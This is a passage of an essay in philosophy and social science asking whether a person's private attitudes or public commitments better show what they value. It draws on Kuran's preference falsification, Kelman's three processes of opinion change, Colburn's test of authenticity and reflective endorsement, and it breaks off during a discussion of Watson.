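# Whether private attitudes or public commitments better represent what a person values

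## What counts as a private attitude and a public commitment

People often uphold norms in public that differ from what they feel or would say in private. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about which better represents what a person values. The question comes up wherever someone has to act on other people's values, as in elections, opinion surveys and, more recently, the training of AI systems. A private attitude is what a person feels, wants or thinks about something and would express if no one could reward or punish them for it. A public commitment is a value or norm that a person upholds in front of others, so that others may hold them to it.

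A hypothetical manager recommends people for promotion. In meetings and in written guidance to his team leaders, he upholds the rule that promotion goes to whoever does the work best, whatever their background. Privately, he is drawn to people like himself. He warms to candidates who went to a similar school and share his sense of humor, and he would rather work with them. He has told nobody at the firm, but he might admit it to his brother or on a questionnaire he trusted to be anonymous.

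Observers could call the manager's pull his real preference, a bias, a temptation or unexamined snobbery, and they could call the rule his principle, his job or his act. Few of these words are neutral. Calling the pull a temptation assumes that his values lie with the rule, while calling the rule an act assumes that they lie with the pull. The labels "private attitude" and "public commitment" leave open which of the two, if either, he values. Valuing something means caring about it in a way that goes beyond wanting it. Theories differ on what more it takes, and one family of them looks to what a person endorses on reflection.

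### Kuran's definitions

The best-known terms for the gap come from the economist Timur Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In the passage that Econlib reproduces, a person's public preference is the one he conveys to others, and his private preference is "what he would express in the absence of social pressures". Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. The usual illustration is a guest at his boss's dinner party. In the philosopher Loren Lomasky's review of the book, the guest finds both the food and the company tasteless but tells his host, as warmly as he can, how delighted he is to be there.

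Kuran explains such choices by three kinds of benefit, which Eric Rasmusen's *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996) illustrates with numbers. Suppose positions on an issue run from 0 to 100. Intrinsic utility is what a person gets from the outcome itself, and for this person it peaks at 30. Expressive utility comes from speaking his own mind, and Kuran assumes that it also peaks at 30. Reputational utility comes from how other people respond to what he declares, and here it peaks at 70. If he cares little about reputation, he declares 30. If he thinks his declaration will not affect the outcome and he cares little about self-expression, he declares 70. More likely he declares something in between. Falsification in this model is therefore a matter of degree, and a person who declares 45 has only partly misrepresented his view.

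This fits the dinner guest, because he has one attitude to one thing, the dinner, and he misreports it. The manager fits less well. If the social pressure vanished, he might say that he would enjoy a team of people like himself, but also that promotion should go to whoever does the best work. In that case he falsifies nothing when he states the rule, and only keeps quiet about what he would enjoy. Or he might stop stating the rule, in which case it was a falsified preference all along. Colleagues who see only his public conduct cannot tell which is true.

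Lomasky thinks Kuran's definition of private preference is somewhat defective, because people disguise their preferences even when nobody is pressuring them, for instance to amuse, to seem bold, or to keep something from a listener for the listener's own good. He gives more weight to the objection that private preferences can themselves be ambiguous. This objection applies to the manager, since removing the pressure might reveal two attitudes where Kuran's definition expects one. Lomasky also observes that public preferences can vary with the audience. A strictly parallel definition of private preference would be whatever a person reveals to himself, and Lomasky suspects that Kuran avoided it because he found the idea of self-revelation opaque.

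People who conform are not always hiding a different private view. Rasmusen mentions a supper party in a Korean restaurant that lets one diner choose the dishes because the others trust that diner's judgment over their own. Similarly, if the manager adopted the promotion rule because colleagues he respected had thought harder about it than he had, he would still support it without the pressure to conform.

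### What "private" can mean

In the cases that interest Kuran, a private preference is one that a person knows he holds but conceals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing Kuran's book in *The New Republic*, describes a Communist country in which almost everyone talks of the leaders' wisdom and almost everyone thinks them scoundrels and fools. That judgment is not hasty or instinctive, and a person can conceal a view that he has weighed for years.

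Other attitudes are private only in the sense that the person has not reflected on them. Nobody has asked the manager whether he prefers people of his own type, and he may never have asked himself. He is not concealing the preference, because he has not yet noticed it.

An automatic attitude is different again because it arises without the person choosing it. One example is the slight pleasure the manager feels when a candidate mentions his old school. He can decide after long thought that this response should carry no weight and still feel it the next morning. Sunstein complains that the word "preferences" covers too much, including beliefs about facts, emotional reactions such as shame, drives, whims, aspirations, considered judgments about what is best, and preferences about one's own preferences, as when someone who dislikes opera wishes he liked it. He concludes that dividing what moves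 people to act into private and public preferences is too crude.

People also use "private" for what somebody does when alone. Economists have long inferred what people prefer from what they choose rather than from what they say, a method called revealed preference. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, objected that the claim behind this method is either trivial or false. A man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but not that he wants a change of government, because he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Solitude would remove the crowd from this example, but other reasons can still make conduct hard to interpret. Suppose the manager, alone with the files on a Sunday, puts an old schoolfellow at the top of the list. He may be acting on the pull he feels toward people from his school, but he may also know this man's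 work best, or be tired and reach for a familiar name. If he instead covers the names and schools before he starts reading, his conduct when alone agrees with the rule he upholds in public and doesn't show the pull, though he feels it as strongly as ever.

Anyone who says that the manager "privately prefers" people like himself needs to specify whether they mean a preference he keeps secret, an unexamined liking, a reflex or a pattern in his conduct. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

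### Lip service, sincere avowal and commitment

To make a public avowal is to declare to others that an attitude or value is one's own. It is lip service when the speaker makes it only to avoid a penalty or gain favour, and does not stand behind it. The manager pays lip service to the promotion rule if he recites it because someone from personnel is in the room, and would otherwise do nothing to uphold it. In a sincere avowal, the speaker means what he says. The political theorist Ben Jones, in *Authenticity in Political Discourse*, likewise describes sincerity as a match between a person's statements and their state of mind.

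A person can sincerely express a value without committing to anything. A guest at a dinner party may mean it when he says that firms ought to promote people fairly, but he takes on no obligation by saying so. When a manager says it to people whose careers depend on him, they can hold him to it, even if he said it grudgingly. A half-hearted statement can therefore become the start of a real commitment.

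Jones holds that authenticity requires more than either sincerity or answerability. A person must consistently uphold the values and commitments that define their identity, for reasons they regard as legitimate, and must be committed to representing those values accurately. A manager who promoted fairly for twenty years purely from fear of a lawsuit he thought absurd would be consistent but not authentic, because he did not regard his reason as legitimate. Jones adds that someone who abandons a commitment whenever it becomes hard gives others cause to doubt that it was ever theirs. But if new information persuades a person that the reasons for a value were mistaken, Jones thinks keeping it would be inauthentic. For him, signs of an honest change include admitting the past error, taking concrete steps to atone for it, and persisting with the new value in adversity.

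Hypocrisy is at the far end of Jones's scale, and he defines it broadly enough to include self-deception and weakness of will. A manager who believes in the rule but sometimes gives in to temptation is something of a hypocrite on this definition. He is not paying lip service, though, and the everyday charge that he "doesn't really believe it" would be false.

### Kelman's three processes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman studied how people come to hold the opinions they express. His doctoral research compared public conformity with private acceptance. Kelman (2006) recounts in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that contradicted their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. He pressed some of them strongly to support the message, with instructions and an assured reward, and left others much freer. The pupils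 under pressure conformed most, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer pupils changed their attitudes most, even those whose essays had opposed the message.

That result supports a simple split between what people say and what they accept. Kelman grew dissatisfied with this split because some cases did not fit it, including ideological conversion and the "thought reform" of prisoners in Communist China. These people came to believe what they professed, but their new beliefs stayed isolated from the rest of their values and depended heavily on outside support. *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguishes three processes instead of two.

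In compliance, a person adopts an opinion to win a favourable reaction from someone or avoid a bad one, and expresses it only when the other person can observe him. In identification, he adopts it because it belongs to a relationship or role, such as doctor or party member, that forms part of his picture of himself. He believes the opinion in private as well as in public, but it comes to mind only while the relationship or role is active. In internalisation, he adopts it because its content fits his existing values. It then enters his thinking wherever those values bear on the matter, although competing values may outweigh it.

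The manager might say in a meeting that promotion goes to whoever does the work best for any of three reasons. He may say it because the director who sets his bonus is listening. He may say it because being a good manager matters to him, and that is what a good manager at this firm thinks. In that case he will believe it at his desk on Sunday but not at his old school's reunion, where he doesn't see himself as a manager. Or he may think it unjust to pass over good people, in which case he will still believe it at the reunion.

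In Kelman's experiment, Black college freshmen each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker appeared to control rewards and punishments that mattered to the students, one was attractive to them as someone they could relate to, one was credible, and one had none of these qualities. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker was salient and able to monitor their answers for one, salient but not monitoring for another, and neither for the last. Opinions they took from the powerful speaker depended on whether he could monitor their answers, and opinions they took from the attractive speaker depended on whether he was salient. Opinions they took from the credible speaker depended on neither.

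This experiment tested fresh opinions formed from a single recording, which are very different from a norm that a manager has lived with for years, and Kelman (1961) warned in *Processes of Opinion Change* that the three processes seldom occur in pure form outside the laboratory. Still, the design shows why anonymity alone may not reveal private attitudes. Students in the middle condition had nobody watching them but still had the speaker in mind. An anonymous staff survey with the firm's name at the top creates much the same condition, so it should screen out compliance but not identification.

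Kelman also did not equate internalisation with rationality. He gives the example of an authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they fit his paranoid view of the world. Those attitudes are internalised but irrational. The manager's pull could be internalised in the same way, closely connected to the other things he cares about, or it could be a reaction unconnected to them.

### Three questions about the manager

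What does the manager value? What would be good evidence of it? If someone has to make a decision that draws on his views, which of those views should count?

If a manager would admit on an anonymous form that he feels drawn to having people like himself around him, it takes further argument to show that this is what he really values, or that a firm that wants to respect its managers' values should survey them anonymously and act on the replies. The form is good evidence of the feeling because anonymity removes the fear of a penalty, a known source of distortion. But whether feeling drawn to something amounts to valuing it is a question for a theory of valuing, and no questionnaire can settle it. Even if he did value having people like himself around him, the firm could have good reason to keep that out of its promotion policy, just as it could have good reason to hold him to a rule he doesn't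 care about.

Kuran's vocabulary makes it easier to confuse evidence of what a person wants with a judgment about which wants are really their own. When he speaks of what a person would express without social pressures, he describes the conditions under which to ask, which concerns evidence. But he also describes preference falsification as misrepresenting one's "genuine wants", as quoted in The Hindu, and the word "genuine" implies a judgment about which wants are the person's own.

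Jones points out that other people can observe what a man says and does, but not his inner values. They can tell when his words and deeds conflict, but they can never be certain that both fully match his inner values, though Jones allows that outward consistency over a long period is compelling evidence that they do. Some disagreements would remain even with complete evidence. Sunstein imagines a racist who would like a racial hierarchy and is ashamed of wanting it, and suggests that the man's public statements capture what, in a sense, he really thinks. Someone could accept every detail of that description and still deny that the public statements are the better guide to what the man values, because they disagree with Sunstein about what it means to value something.

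### From sincerity to authenticity

The private side will seem the obvious answer to many people, partly for historical reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014), a sincere person in earlier times was someone who honestly tried to meet the expectations of his position and did not strive to appear other than he ought. Being true to oneself was a way of being true to others. The manager does rather well by this standard. His position requires him to promote people fairly, he does so, and he does not display feelings that conflict with that role.

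The encyclopedia, drawing on the critic Lionel Trilling, dates the change to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. People came to think of themselves more as individuals than as occupants of a place in the social order, and autobiographies and self-portraits multiplied. They began to see society as artificial, the product of a contract. The philosopher Charles Taylor describes a growing awareness of "inwardness", an internal space that people could contrast with their public selves.

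In 1807 Hegel mocked sincerity as a kind of dumb service. He took his example from Diderot's *Rameau's Nephew*, in which a respectable narrator talks with a man who despises the society that counts him worthless but still wants a better place in it. Hegel saw the narrator as an honest soul who uncritically obeys the prevailing order. The nephew is at odds with himself, but Hegel regarded his alienation as a step toward autonomy that the narrator had not taken.

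Rousseau had by then supplied the more attractive half of the new ideal, that the guide to conduct should come from within. He thought that competitive society forces people into constant role-playing, and that a person who acts on superficial motives while denying what is essential to him commits a kind of self-betrayal. *The New Heloise*, his novel about the harm of suppressing one's deepest motives, went through at least seventy editions before 1800. Readers of Heidegger and Sartre took up the theme after the Second World War, as did the New Left in the 1960s. Over time, people came to value being true to oneself for its own sake rather than as a means to honest dealing. Someone who has grown up with that ideal sees the manager as playing a role that hides a true self.

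The ideal of authenticity does not specify which of the manager's attitudes is his true one. Rousseau thought some inner impulses were more a person's own than others, and he left each person to tell the core from the periphery. The manager's fondness for his own kind might therefore be peripheral and his sense of fairness central. Rousseau trusted the core because he thought human nature was kindly and blamed society for people's vices. Nietzsche and Freud made that trust much harder to keep. Simon Feldman, in a 2014 book that the encyclopedia cites, argues for dropping the ideal altogether because he thinks it rests on confused assumptions about the self, society's corrupting influence, and how much gut feelings reveal about a person's values.

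## The argument that the private attitude is the real one

A person can locate the manager's values in his private pull without sharing Rousseau's trust in human nature. It is enough to notice that people often say things because they fear what will happen if they don't. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

- Social pressure distorts what people say about their attitudes.
- An attitude that someone expresses without pressure is free of that distortion.
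- An undistorted attitude is the person's own.
- So the private attitude is what the person values.

Kuran's talk of genuine wants and falsified preferences leads naturally to this argument, though he does not put it in this form and cares more about why regimes last or collapse than about what people value. People seem to assume something like it when they claim to know what a colleague "really thinks".

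Pressure can make someone misdescribe an attitude, as when a guest falsely praises his boss's dinner, but it can also change the attitude itself. An accurate report may therefore describe an attitude that pressure produced, so accuracy alone does not show that the attitude is the person's own.

### Where the argument works best

Sunstein, in *The New Republic*, retells one of Kuran's cases, in which the Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak as an enemy of the Soviet Union for writing *Doctor Zhivago*, although its members widely admired both him and the novel. According to *Writers in Exile* (1983), an article in *Partisan Review*, the Union required loyal work, and expelled writers lost their privileges and often their livelihoods. Pasternak, Akhmatova and Solzhenitsyn were all expelled. A vote under such a threat is almost no evidence that the voters thought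 Pasternak an enemy. If one of them went home and told his wife he was ashamed of himself, most people would believe what he told her over how he voted.

According to CEPA's *Back in the USSR*, however, few of Pasternak's critics had read the banned novel, so most of them can't have admired it. Some may have admired his poems or thought that the Union was treating a colleague disgracefully, and others may not have cared. Because the vote was coerced, it isn't evidence of either hostility or admiration. Evidence of admiration would have to come from the members' letters or private conversations.

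Pasternak's own telegrams are a clearer example. Two days after hearing that he had won the Nobel Prize, he told the Swedish Academy that he was thankful, touched and proud. Four days later he refused the prize, citing the meaning that his society had given it. Both telegrams came from the same man about the same prize, but the pressure on him had grown, so hardly anyone would take the refusal to show how he felt about winning. He wrote that he must refuse, and he didn't claim to have stopped wanting the prize.

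Pressure makes public commitments poor evidence of what people valued in these cases, and publicity matters only because it exposes people to pressure. Some writers later publicly resigned from the Union, indignant at its conduct, and gave up all the benefits of membership. Their resignations are better evidence of what they valued than most private remarks could be, because every incentive favored staying.

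In Kuran's account of ordinary life under communism, people joined organizations they abhorred, cheered speakers they despised and ostracized dissidents they admired. Someone in that position, like the dinner guest but unlike the manager, has a single attitude to the matter, so it is natural to call it his real one.

### Whether an answer without pressure is undistorted

The fall of communism in Eastern Europe is an imperfect test of private attitudes, because what people said afterward may not match what they had privately thought before. Sunstein quotes a Hungarian who remarked, a year after the revolution, that Communists had been running the country twelve months earlier and now nobody could find one. Kuran argues that visible opposition made it safer to speak, so what people said moved closer to what they privately wanted. That surely explains part of the change, but if the Communists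 all disappeared within a year, there was presumably also a new pressure to oppose communism. Kuran allows that past a tipping point, supporting the old order damages a person's reputation, and the rush into opposition can create discontent among people who had been content.

Sunstein made a similar point about affirmative action in the United States. Kuran argued that its critics had kept quiet for fear of being treated as racists or traitors to the cause. Sunstein doubted that they had ever been so quiet, and thought that by 1995 the pressure had reversed in many circles, so that defenders of the policy risked their reputations.

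Anonymity should make people more candid about their private attitudes. Sunstein mentions findings that an interviewer's race strongly affects what people say, so even one stranger can matter. Some survey researchers therefore use list experiments, which work well against the fear of exposure. They show half the sample a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many of the statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual revealing whether they do.

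However, a respondent with nothing to fear is still in a particular situation. He is alone and perhaps in a hurry, nobody will ask for his reasons, and his answer will affect nobody he can see. Suppose the manager spends two minutes on an anonymous form and ticks the box for preferring colleagues like himself. That evening he has to explain to a good candidate why she did not get the job, and he finds that he cares a great deal about having been fair. Neither occasion is neutral. Sunstein holds that most preferences depend on the context in which people express them. If he is right, a person may answer differently in each of the many situations without social pressure.

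It is also hard to say what would count as an absence of pressure. A man who drinks too much may cut back because his father shouts at him, because his boss threatens to fire him, because the same boss explains that the firm can only afford people who get the work done, or because a doctor tells him that his liver is failing. The shouting is clearly pressure and the doctor's report is information, but the boss's explanation is some of each. Someone who wants to know what the man would choose without pressure has to decide which of these to take away, and if they take away all of them, he won't know that his liver is failing.

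An anonymous form can still reveal more about people's attitudes than a show of hands in front of the police. When people hide their views mainly because of one known penalty, removing it helps a lot. But their answers are not always free of social influence once the penalty is gone.

### Pressure that changes the attitude

Kuran describes how social pressure changes private attitudes. Sunstein gives the example of someone who believes that girls should have the same schooling as boys, in a country where that view is unwelcome. Holding a belief that everyone else finds stupid or offensive is distressing, and the person may eventually give up the belief to relieve the distress. Kuran applies this to the Indian caste system. Members of every caste, including the lowest, ostracized people who showed discontent. Those who might have joined a caste-free settlement therefore waited until one looked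 likely to succeed, and nobody founded one. He also cites evidence that Hindu ideology led many untouchables to accept their deprivations as fair.

*The Unthinkable and the Unthought* (Kuran, 1993) extends the account to whole societies. When people misrepresent their beliefs, public discussion gets poorer, and so does private knowledge, since people learn much of what they know from public discussion. Within a generation, this happens because people base many of their judgments on social proof, taking the fact that others believe something as a reason to believe it. Between generations, it happens because people tend not to think about questions that their forebears treated as settled. A belief that was once unthinkable, in the sense that decent people would not voice it, can end up unthought. Kuran distinguishes hard beliefs, which a person bases on observation, inference and analysis,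 from soft beliefs, which rest on social proof alone and so lose their support when the people around that person change what they believe or what they say they believe.

If social pressure has led people to sincerely accept a norm, an anonymous survey would find that acceptance and no falsified preferences. The argument for the private attitude would then count the acceptance as what they value, which is an odd result for an argument whose appeal is that it separates people's values from the effects of pressure.

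The same difficulty arises with what philosophers call adaptive preferences, where people's wishes shrink to fit what is available without their realizing why. The usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Ben Colburn imagines a woman who responds to endemic sexism at work by giving up her ambition to run the company. She now sincerely prefers a less powerful role and would say so in public or in private. Colburn thinks it is an open question whether her life would go better if she wanted something else.

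Sunstein challenges the authenticity of private preferences in general. A racist's private views may come from his family or neighborhood, and a public taboo on voicing them may be a good corrective. Sunstein adds that few people have reached fully independent judgments about public policy. He suggests that what Kuran calls public preferences "may be especially authentic", since people often say in public what they believe to be right or fair, while their private wishes may seem selfish even to them.

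If private attitudes come from other people, they have no claim to be purer than public ones. But public norms come from other people too, so a social origin doesn't favor the public side. There is reason to favor it only when the person agrees on reflection with what he says in public. The racist who is ashamed of his racism does agree, but the party member who praised the leaders while thinking them scoundrels did not. Sunstein writes only that public preferences are "sometimes" the authentic ones, and his evidence supports no more than that.

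He also judges social pressures partly by their content. He sees little to regret in the pressure not to defend Hitler, but a great deal to regret where people can't criticize communism. This is a sensible view of which pressures a society should want, but it doesn't help determine what a person values, because a good taboo may keep somebody from saying what he does value.

### Going back to before the pressure

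One defense of the private side holds that a person's real preferences are the ones he had before others pressured him to change them. On this view, coercion can make a person misreport his wishes even to himself. Suppose adults shame a boy for his sexual interest, and he learns first to hide it and then to regard it as alien. He grows up sincerely believing in chastity, but he repeatedly breaks the rule and regrets it each time. Some people call this preference inversion, in which pressure against a person's wish leads him to profess the opposite. His private confession is then no better evidence of his real preference than his public speech.

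The best evidence that the private attitude is the real one comes from people who grew up in strict Christian communities and report that sex still distressed them after they married, even though their own rules then approved of it. If they had learned to value marriage, the distress should have gone, so they seem to have learned an aversion to sex instead. A comparison with other apes is weaker evidence. A subordinate male chimpanzee will cover his erection with his hand when a dominant male turns up, but this shows only that he is hiding his desire, not that the desire has changed.

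An earlier preference need not be a better one. A small child would happily eat sweets all day, and adults press him not to, often clumsily and with a good deal of shaming. Suppose that as a grown man he lets himself eat as many as he likes and finds them disgusting beyond a small amount. The adults were passing on something true about sweets, and undoing their influence would only restore a small child's appetite. Defenders of the idea of inversion can reply that the real preference is the one that would be stable on reflection without coercion, whether or not it came first. This makes reflection the test of which attitude is real.

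The results of pressure may show whether it is harmful or useful. Harmful pressure leaves people in lasting conflict with themselves, and when they break the norm, they fall into cycles of shame and indulgence instead of learning. But the same upbringing can make one child content and another miserable, and knowing that a pressure was harmful doesn't show which of the resulting attitudes a person values.

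### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn offers a more careful repair, asking what makes some preferences authentic and rejecting several answers that a defender of the private attitude might give. Authenticity can't just be freedom from other people's influence, because then his love of Handel would be inauthentic if a friend had lent him a CD to get him hooked, while an addiction that nobody had encouraged would be authentic. Nor must an authentic preference be consciously formed, because a man can wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis without knowing why, and there need be nothing wrong with his wanting it. Requiring that a preference belong to the "true self" doesn't help either. If authentic preferences make up the true self, nobody can use the true self to find them. If the true self exists independently of them, someone has to explain what it is and how anybody could know about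 it.

His own proposal is that a preference is inauthentic if its explanation is covert, meaning necessarily hidden from the person who has the preference. More exactly, an explanation is covert when three conditions hold. Some set of true propositions, given general laws such as those of psychology, necessitates the preference. The person does not believe that set of propositions. Finally, those propositions could not explain the preference while the person believed them.

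Colburn uses the story of the New Jersey cinema as a thought experiment, although the marketing man behind it admitted to faking his evidence. During a film, the cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too fast for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. Somebody then tells a member of the audience what happened. She may stop wanting ice cream. She may go on wanting it for reasons of her own, in which case the advertisements were not the real explanation. Or she may be unable to shake off the desire and come to regard it as an unwelcome craving. None of these outcomes leaves her comfortable with the desire while knowing that the hidden advertisements explain it. Likewise, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour while believing that he thinks so only because he couldn't jump high enough.

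Suppose the manager ranks an old schoolfellow first and believes he does so because of the man's sound judgment. If the real explanation is the school, and the preference couldn't survive his discovering this, it is inauthentic by Colburn's test. But he may also be right that he likes working with people of his own sort because he finds them easy company. That liking passes, because it doesn't depend on his being unaware of its cause. His support for the promotion rule can also pass or fail. It would fail if he thought he supported the rule because it is fair, but he actually did so only because his director rewards people who support it, and he would stop if he learned this. Both private attitudes and public commitments can therefore pass or fail the test, which gives no general advantage to the private ones.

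The test is still an improvement on the idea that an attitude must be free of social influence, because it explains what is wrong with hypnosis and sour grapes without condemning everything that people learn from their friends. Colburn supports it because he thinks that a person's own view of what matters to him has some authority over what makes his life go well, and that the person loses this authority when the reasons he would give are not the reasons that move him.

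The test still counts many preferences as authentic, though. Colburn accepts that stupid and malicious preferences can be authentic, but adds that nobody is obliged to let people satisfy them. A low-caste man who knows that religious teaching formed his acceptance of his position, and who goes on accepting it, would also pass. Colburn holds that any complaint about people knowingly trimming their ambitions to unjust circumstances is not directly about authenticity. The test is also hard to apply, because an observer has to know both the true explanation of a preference and what would happen if the person learned it. For a liking that goes back to a man's schooldays, hardly anybody knows either.

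### Felt attraction as the measure

Another argument for the private attitude relies on how an attitude feels, regardless of where it came from. John Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, proposes that people find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which of them feel "yummy", meaning that the thought brings longing and a sense that they would be more complete. His own list includes a great night of dancing, certain restaurant dishes and a mathematical theory of how minds work inside. By contrast, he thinks that what people call goodness consists of the messages they spread about what others should value. He learned these from parents, teachers, books and films. Some of them help strangers trust one another, while others seem designed to make children easier to manage.

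His central case is a gay man in a society that condemns attraction between men. The condemnation rarely removes the attraction, but it adds shame, or loneliness if he hides what he feels. This case supports the private attitude as strongly as Pasternak's telegrams do, and it adds a further reason, since the man has had every opportunity to adopt the norm as his own view and hasn't.

Wentworth does not recommend acting on impulse. He describes a man, Albert, who throws out all of public morality, does whatever appeals to him at the moment, and ends up broke, friendless, ill or in prison. In a follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), he argues that people can keep the good parts of public morality without most of the rest. A reader asked how to pick out the good parts.

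Another reader of the original essay raised the objection that most changes the argument. The reader described a twelve-year-old girl who loves the look of a crop top with giant sweatpants. She got this taste from older teenagers and celebrities, but would be insulted to hear that she was copying them. When her parents praise kindness, she rolls her eyes. Both messages come from other people, but she has absorbed only the first. Wentworth answered that the style is one of her values if it excites her in itself, but not if she is acting from anxiety or a wish to be liked. When a reader mentioned Communists who longed for communism so much that they endured torture for it, he agreed that a message absorbed into a person's feelings has become part of that person's actual values.

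That is a large concession, and it seems right. It means that the public norm and the private attitude are judged by the same test, and the person values whichever one he feels drawn to. If the thought of a fair promotion pleases the manager, and the thought of passing over the best candidate sickens him a little, then by this measure he values the rule he upholds in public. He may also value having people like himself around him.

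The feeling may not be a good measure of what a person values. One reader values helping sick friends on reflection, but feels only annoyance at the thought of shopping for a friend and driving the groceries over. Wentworth's account seems to imply that he doesn't value it, and the reader objected that people don't use the word that way. Wentworth might reply that the reader should picture the friend fed and recovering. He does something similar himself. The thought of his mathematical theory first makes him wince, because he has tried and failed to build it, so he sets the wince aside and imagines the finished theory. But then what a person turns out to value depends on which part of the picture he attends to, and the feeling doesn't determine which part that should be.

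Readers also raised the case of a sadist who loves torturing animals and whose whole society has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the man would have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends, but that if nearly all humans enjoyed it, then by their own values they should do it. Many people will find this repellent. The case is still a weaker objection than that of the sick friend, because one can accept that the sadist values torture and deny that anyone should take his values into account.

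### Private choices as the measure

The economist Robin Hanson puts little trust in what people say about themselves, even when they are sincere. In *What Hypocrisy Feels Like* he describes two ways of thinking. In "far" mode, people think abstractly and hypothetically, and present a socially desirable image. In "near" mode, they deal with concrete things. Hanson argues that near thinking governs their real private choices and is closer to what they really want. For example, people readily say that they want a world of peace, justice and fraternity and would make sacrifices for it, but they find reasons to dislike such a world as soon as somebody describes it in detail. Hanson thinks this is because they want to rise above others, and a perfect society would give them few chances to do so.

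He supports this with a study of 87,000 people in Britain, in which a person's income rank predicted life satisfaction, while income itself did not after the researchers controlled for rank. A reader pointed out that the effect was small, estimating that a ten percent rise in rank corresponded to a gain of about 1.8 percent in satisfaction, so other things account for nearly all of it. There are other reasons to dislike a detailed utopia. Every concrete description leaves out something that somebody cares about, and people may reasonably distrust whoever describes it.

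Hanson has better evidence in *Toward Honest Ideals*. He quotes research in which romantic motives made women more helpful in public but not in private, and made men more helpful where they could display heroism or dominance. He says people probably favor their ideals more when they are talking rather than acting, when the act demands little of them, when nobody is likely to check their words against their later conduct, when many people are watching, and when those people matter to them and like the ideal. If a firm professed fairness in hiring but followed it only where the gain to its image outweighed the cost to its profits, Hanson notes, everyone would call this cynical public relations, even if the firm's spokespeople believed every word. He thinks the same description fits individuals.

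Some items on that list prove little. People buy less beef when the price goes up, even if they still like beef, and they may likewise practice less fairness when it requires more sacrifice, even if they still value it. The items about spectators are stronger evidence. If the manager applied the promotion rule only when colleagues could see him, there would be a strong case that he valued looking fair. But if he covers the names on the files when he is alone on a Sunday, he doesn't fit that pattern, and Hanson's argument gives no reason to doubt that he values fairness.

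Hanson's own summary is also milder than the claim that private choices reveal what a person really wants. He concludes that people are mistaken about how much their wants depend on context. Someone who is more generous in company than alone wants different things in the two settings, and what they want when alone also depends on context.

Private, concrete conduct can be a very bad guide to what a person values. A reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder, commenting on an essay by Scott Alexander, described having to touch a red dish every time they went out the back door, because of a nagging doubt that their mother would die otherwise. The reader knew the dish had nothing to do with it. This was a real, concrete choice with nobody there to impress, but it satisfied no want that the reader would recognize.

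Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) responds to a cruder view related to Hanson's, which Alexander found in a blog comment and in the writing of the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan's example is a drunk who loses his wife and children and says that he was a fool. Caplan suggests that the man may simply prefer alcohol to his family, and claim to want to change because people pity a repentant sinner and recoil from an unrepentant one. Alexander calls this the Cynic's Theory, and contrasts it with the Naive Theory, on which the man really wants to stop but some unconscious force takes over his actions.

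Alexander doubts that people who struggle with themselves are lying. He has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and people on diets generally don't eat cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or they feel guilty if they do. So the Cynic has to hold that the conscious mind sincerely believes what it would be useful for others to believe. Alexander argues that the two theories then describe the same facts. In both, the conscious mind determines what a person says and thinks, and the unconscious mind determines what the person does. The theories differ only over which preference to define as real and worthy of sympathy. Economists may have good professional reasons to care about what people buy, but that doesn't mean purchases show what people really want. Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason and respond to morality, and the unconscious can't.

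Alexander noted that Hanson's argument was related but very different, so his essay does not refute Hanson. Much of it still applies, because Hanson also grants that people believe in their ideals. Hanson and a critic could agree about every experiment on near and far thinking and still disagree over which kind shows what a person wants. Alexander perhaps goes too far in treating the choice as purely one of definition. If people's ideals never affected what they did unobserved, it would be hard to see them as more than decoration. His own secret efforts against procrastination count because they show a professed wish affecting his behavior when nobody was watching.

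### How much of the argument is left

The argument is right about evidence. What people say under threat is a poor guide to what they think, and what they can say safely is usually a better one. This applies to the writers' vote, Pasternak's refusal and much ordinary politeness. It is a reason to discount the public statement, but only other evidence can establish what the private attitude was.

The inference that an undistorted attitude is the person's own works only with a restriction like Colburn's, and that restriction can disqualify private attitudes as easily as public ones. The last step, from a person's own attitude to what that person values, has the least support. Colburn mentions a smoker who wishes she weren't addicted. Her craving is private, no social pressure distorts it, and she knows where it comes from. She would still deny that she values smoking, and it is hard to see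 how a defender of the private attitude could answer her.

The Pasternak case can mislead because the private attitude in it is also one that a decent person would stand by. Suppose that one member of the Union had envied Pasternak for years. He votes to denounce him out of fear, like everyone else, but he is also secretly thrilled to see Pasternak fall, and he hates himself for it. If the private attitude is the real one, then he valued Pasternak's ruin and his vote expressed that value. Few people would describe him that way, because he disowns the feeling.

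## Valuing as reflective endorsement

The envious writer wants to see Pasternak ruined but wishes he didn't. Since the early 1970s, several philosophers have used such conflicts to distinguish wanting something from valuing it. They hold that a person's values depend on which of his motives he endorses after reflection.

A parent has been up since four with a crying two-year-old, and by breakfast she badly wants to scream at the child. This private attitude is real, and she would happily admit it to any other parent, but she doesn't value screaming at children. She would be astonished if anyone inferred from her mood that she did.

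### Wanting without valuing

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson uses harsher examples. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson claims that these people want to do these things but give them no value at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

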